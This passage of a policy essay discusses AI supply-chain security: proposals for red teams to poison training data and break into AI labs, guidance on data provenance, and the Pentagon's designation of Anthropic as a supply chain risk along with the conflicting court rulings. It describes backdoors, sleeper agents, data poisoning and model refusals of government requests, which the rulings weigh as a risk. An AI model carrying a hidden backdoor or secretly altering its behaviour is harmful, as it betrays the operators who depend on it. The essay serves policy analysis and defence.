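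AI systems from different developers probably can't be completely independent, because large developers all collect much of their text from the same public internet. Using separate companies protects better against an insider or an edit to stored weights than against corrupted public text, because an insider or edit would usually affect only one company. The most independent substitute may be one that does not use AI, such as staff who can still plan an operation by hand. To keep those skills, the state would have to pay people to practise work that a machine normally does.

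Each additional supplier costs money to evaluate and gives an attacker another way in. A small country might get more protection from one well-examined model and a manual substitute than from three models it lacks the staff to examine.

### Two proposals for the US government

Banerjee and Aarne make four recommendations. Intelligence agencies would test AI companies' security by trying to break in, while private specialists tried to poison the most advanced models. NIST would write voluntary security standards covering a model's whole life. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where developers and security agencies could share warnings. Government research agencies would hire three programme managers to fund work on detecting subversion, securing training systems, and monitoring models in use. The recommendations cover only the most advanced models, to spare smaller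 developers the expense. A ministry that adapted an older open-weight model might therefore get little direct help.

Miyazono, writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a $250 million pilot run by a new AI Security Office. Red teams would try to poison training data and break into leading AI companies, and defending teams would try to stop them. The pilot is modeled on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise that exposed weaknesses in American military networks and led to the forerunner of US Cyber Command.

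The office would sign contracts worth $185 million. Fourteen, of $10 million each, would go to attacking and defending teams, and three, of $15 million each, would pay for secure computing clusters and prototypes of highly secure data centres. If the pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a programme costing billions, which might include background checks on staff who handle training data or models. Miyazono thinks TrojAI, the government's existing research programme, addressed the right problem but was too small and had too little contact with the leading companies.

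The timetable looks optimistic. The red teams would start poisoning data on day 60 and have to demonstrate the effect on released models by day 180. That gives them four months, but a member of Pliny's circle had predicted that poisoned text would take about six months to appear in new models. If the teams failed, nobody would know whether poisoning was difficult or the deadline was too early. The break-in exercise would be easier to interpret, because it would be clear whether a team had reached the weights.

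Several methods work on some backdoors, so Miyazono's claim that there are no known strategies for detecting, preventing or mitigating sleeper agents is too strong.

### Official guidance and outside audits

In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and the FBI, with agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand, published *AI Data Security*. The agencies advise organisations to record where their data came from, check it with hashes and sign trusted versions. In 2023, British and American agencies had recommended that operators of critical systems be ready to switch to an alternative if a supplier falls short on security.

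Britain has had a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* since January 2025. Under the code, developers should publish hashes of the model components they pass on. Anyone who adopts a released model should test it again and be able to justify using one that is poorly documented.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published requirements for public AI services in 2024. Developers must assess a data source before collecting from it, and people must inspect a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data. The inspectors mainly look for content that Chinese law prohibits, and they would be unlikely to find a backdoor, because a sample that small would almost certainly miss a few hundred poisoned documents among hundreds of millions. The committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from the same year, covers poisoned data and flaws that pass from one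 model to others built on it. Its section on supply chains deals more with foreign export restrictions, which could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

A supplier could follow all this advice and still deliver a compromised model. The guidance is most useful as a list of questions for buyers to ask, and a supplier that can't answer them is a greater risk than one that can.

Outside audits might add some confidence. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). It is unclear whether the audits will cover tampering, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. An auditor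 could confirm that a company has good rules on access to its weights without examining any model for backdoors.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

American law allows officials to exclude a supplier because of what it might do to a product, before anyone has found tampering. In March 2026 the Pentagon used two such laws against Anthropic.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had received top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The contract dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.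 It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for combat without human control, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The formal designation as a supply chain risk was dated 3 March.

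Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who was also negotiating the contract, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that the military would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors and was controlled by a hostile company. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

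Anthropic said that it could not reach, alter or switch off a model the military was already running, or see what users typed into it. Each new version replaces the old one completely, and cloud companies and the Pentagon test it before use. The Pentagon offered no evidence against this. On 17 March Michael had told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions, and the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" one.

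A more realistic fear is that a developer could plant a backdoor in its next model and the tests before deployment might not find it. But this applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining objection to Anthropic in particular was that it did not trust the company, partly because of how Anthropic had criticised the Pentagon in public.

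### Two courts and two laws

The challenges went to different courts because the laws give them different roles.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court |
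| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She saw no "articulable basis" for expecting the company to sabotage its own model. The Pentagon had also skipped a risk assessment that its rules require from the under secretary for intelligence, and nothing in its records showed that it had considered milder measures.

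Lin also doubted that the government believed its own warning. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. Government agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, its most powerful model at the time. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still stop buying from Anthropic in the ordinary way.

One of her points is technically weaker. She noted that the Pentagon had not explained why its own tests would fail to find hidden biases. The Pentagon could have reasonably answered that tests miss backdoors with rare triggers. But that would have been a reason to distrust every AI supplier, so it would not have justified singling out this one.

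The D.C. Circuit took a different view in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (No. 26-1049, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a national security risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had sometimes refused requests from government users. Lin had discussed one such refusal, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

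The meaning of "manipulate" decided the case. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. On that reading, Anthropic's open restrictions counted as manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but considered them irrelevant. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only brief on the government's side, argued that a supplier's power to withhold or alter important technology can endanger an operation even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

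The majority also answered Anthropic's denial that it could interfere with deployed models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that they reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber". The point about dependence is fair, because a customer who never updates soon has an obsolete model. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

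Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and concluded that it refers to deliberate, deceptive acts. In her view, the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions a "spectacular overreach", according to *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026).

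The D.C. majority held only that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Neither court found that Anthropic had tampered with a model. The restrictions at issue were public, so they were not a backdoor.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements point to a narrower purpose (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three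 major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

A broad law like the one the D.C. Circuit applied has an advantage against backdoors because it doesn't require officials to prove that a model contains one, which they may never be able to do. But the majority's reading of the law also gives suppliers a reason to be less open, since a company that publishes its model's restrictions gives officials grounds to exclude it and one that hides a backdoor does not.

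### What excluding a supplier costs

Excluding a risky supplier removes one possible source of compromise but leaves the government more dependent on the others. Suppose a ministry uses three suppliers whose models have a 3%, 3% and 10% chance of being compromised, and it drops the riskiest. These figures are invented, and the chances are independent except in the last column.

| | All three suppliers | Riskiest one excluded | Riskiest one excluded, and the other two share a model |
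|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is compromised | 15.3% | 5.9% | 3% |
| All are compromised | 0.009% | 0.09% | 3% |

If each model handles secrets that it could leak, the top row matters most, and exclusion helps. If the models are there to replace or check one another, the bottom row matters more, and exclusion makes a total failure 10 times as likely, or more than 300 times as likely if the two remaining suppliers share a model. With only two suppliers, the ministry also has no majority to follow when their models disagree.

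The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic ended its reliance on a single model but also left it with one fewer supplier, and few companies make models this capable. If the Pentagon later finds a backdoor in a replacement model, or falls out with another supplier over terms, it will have fewer alternatives.
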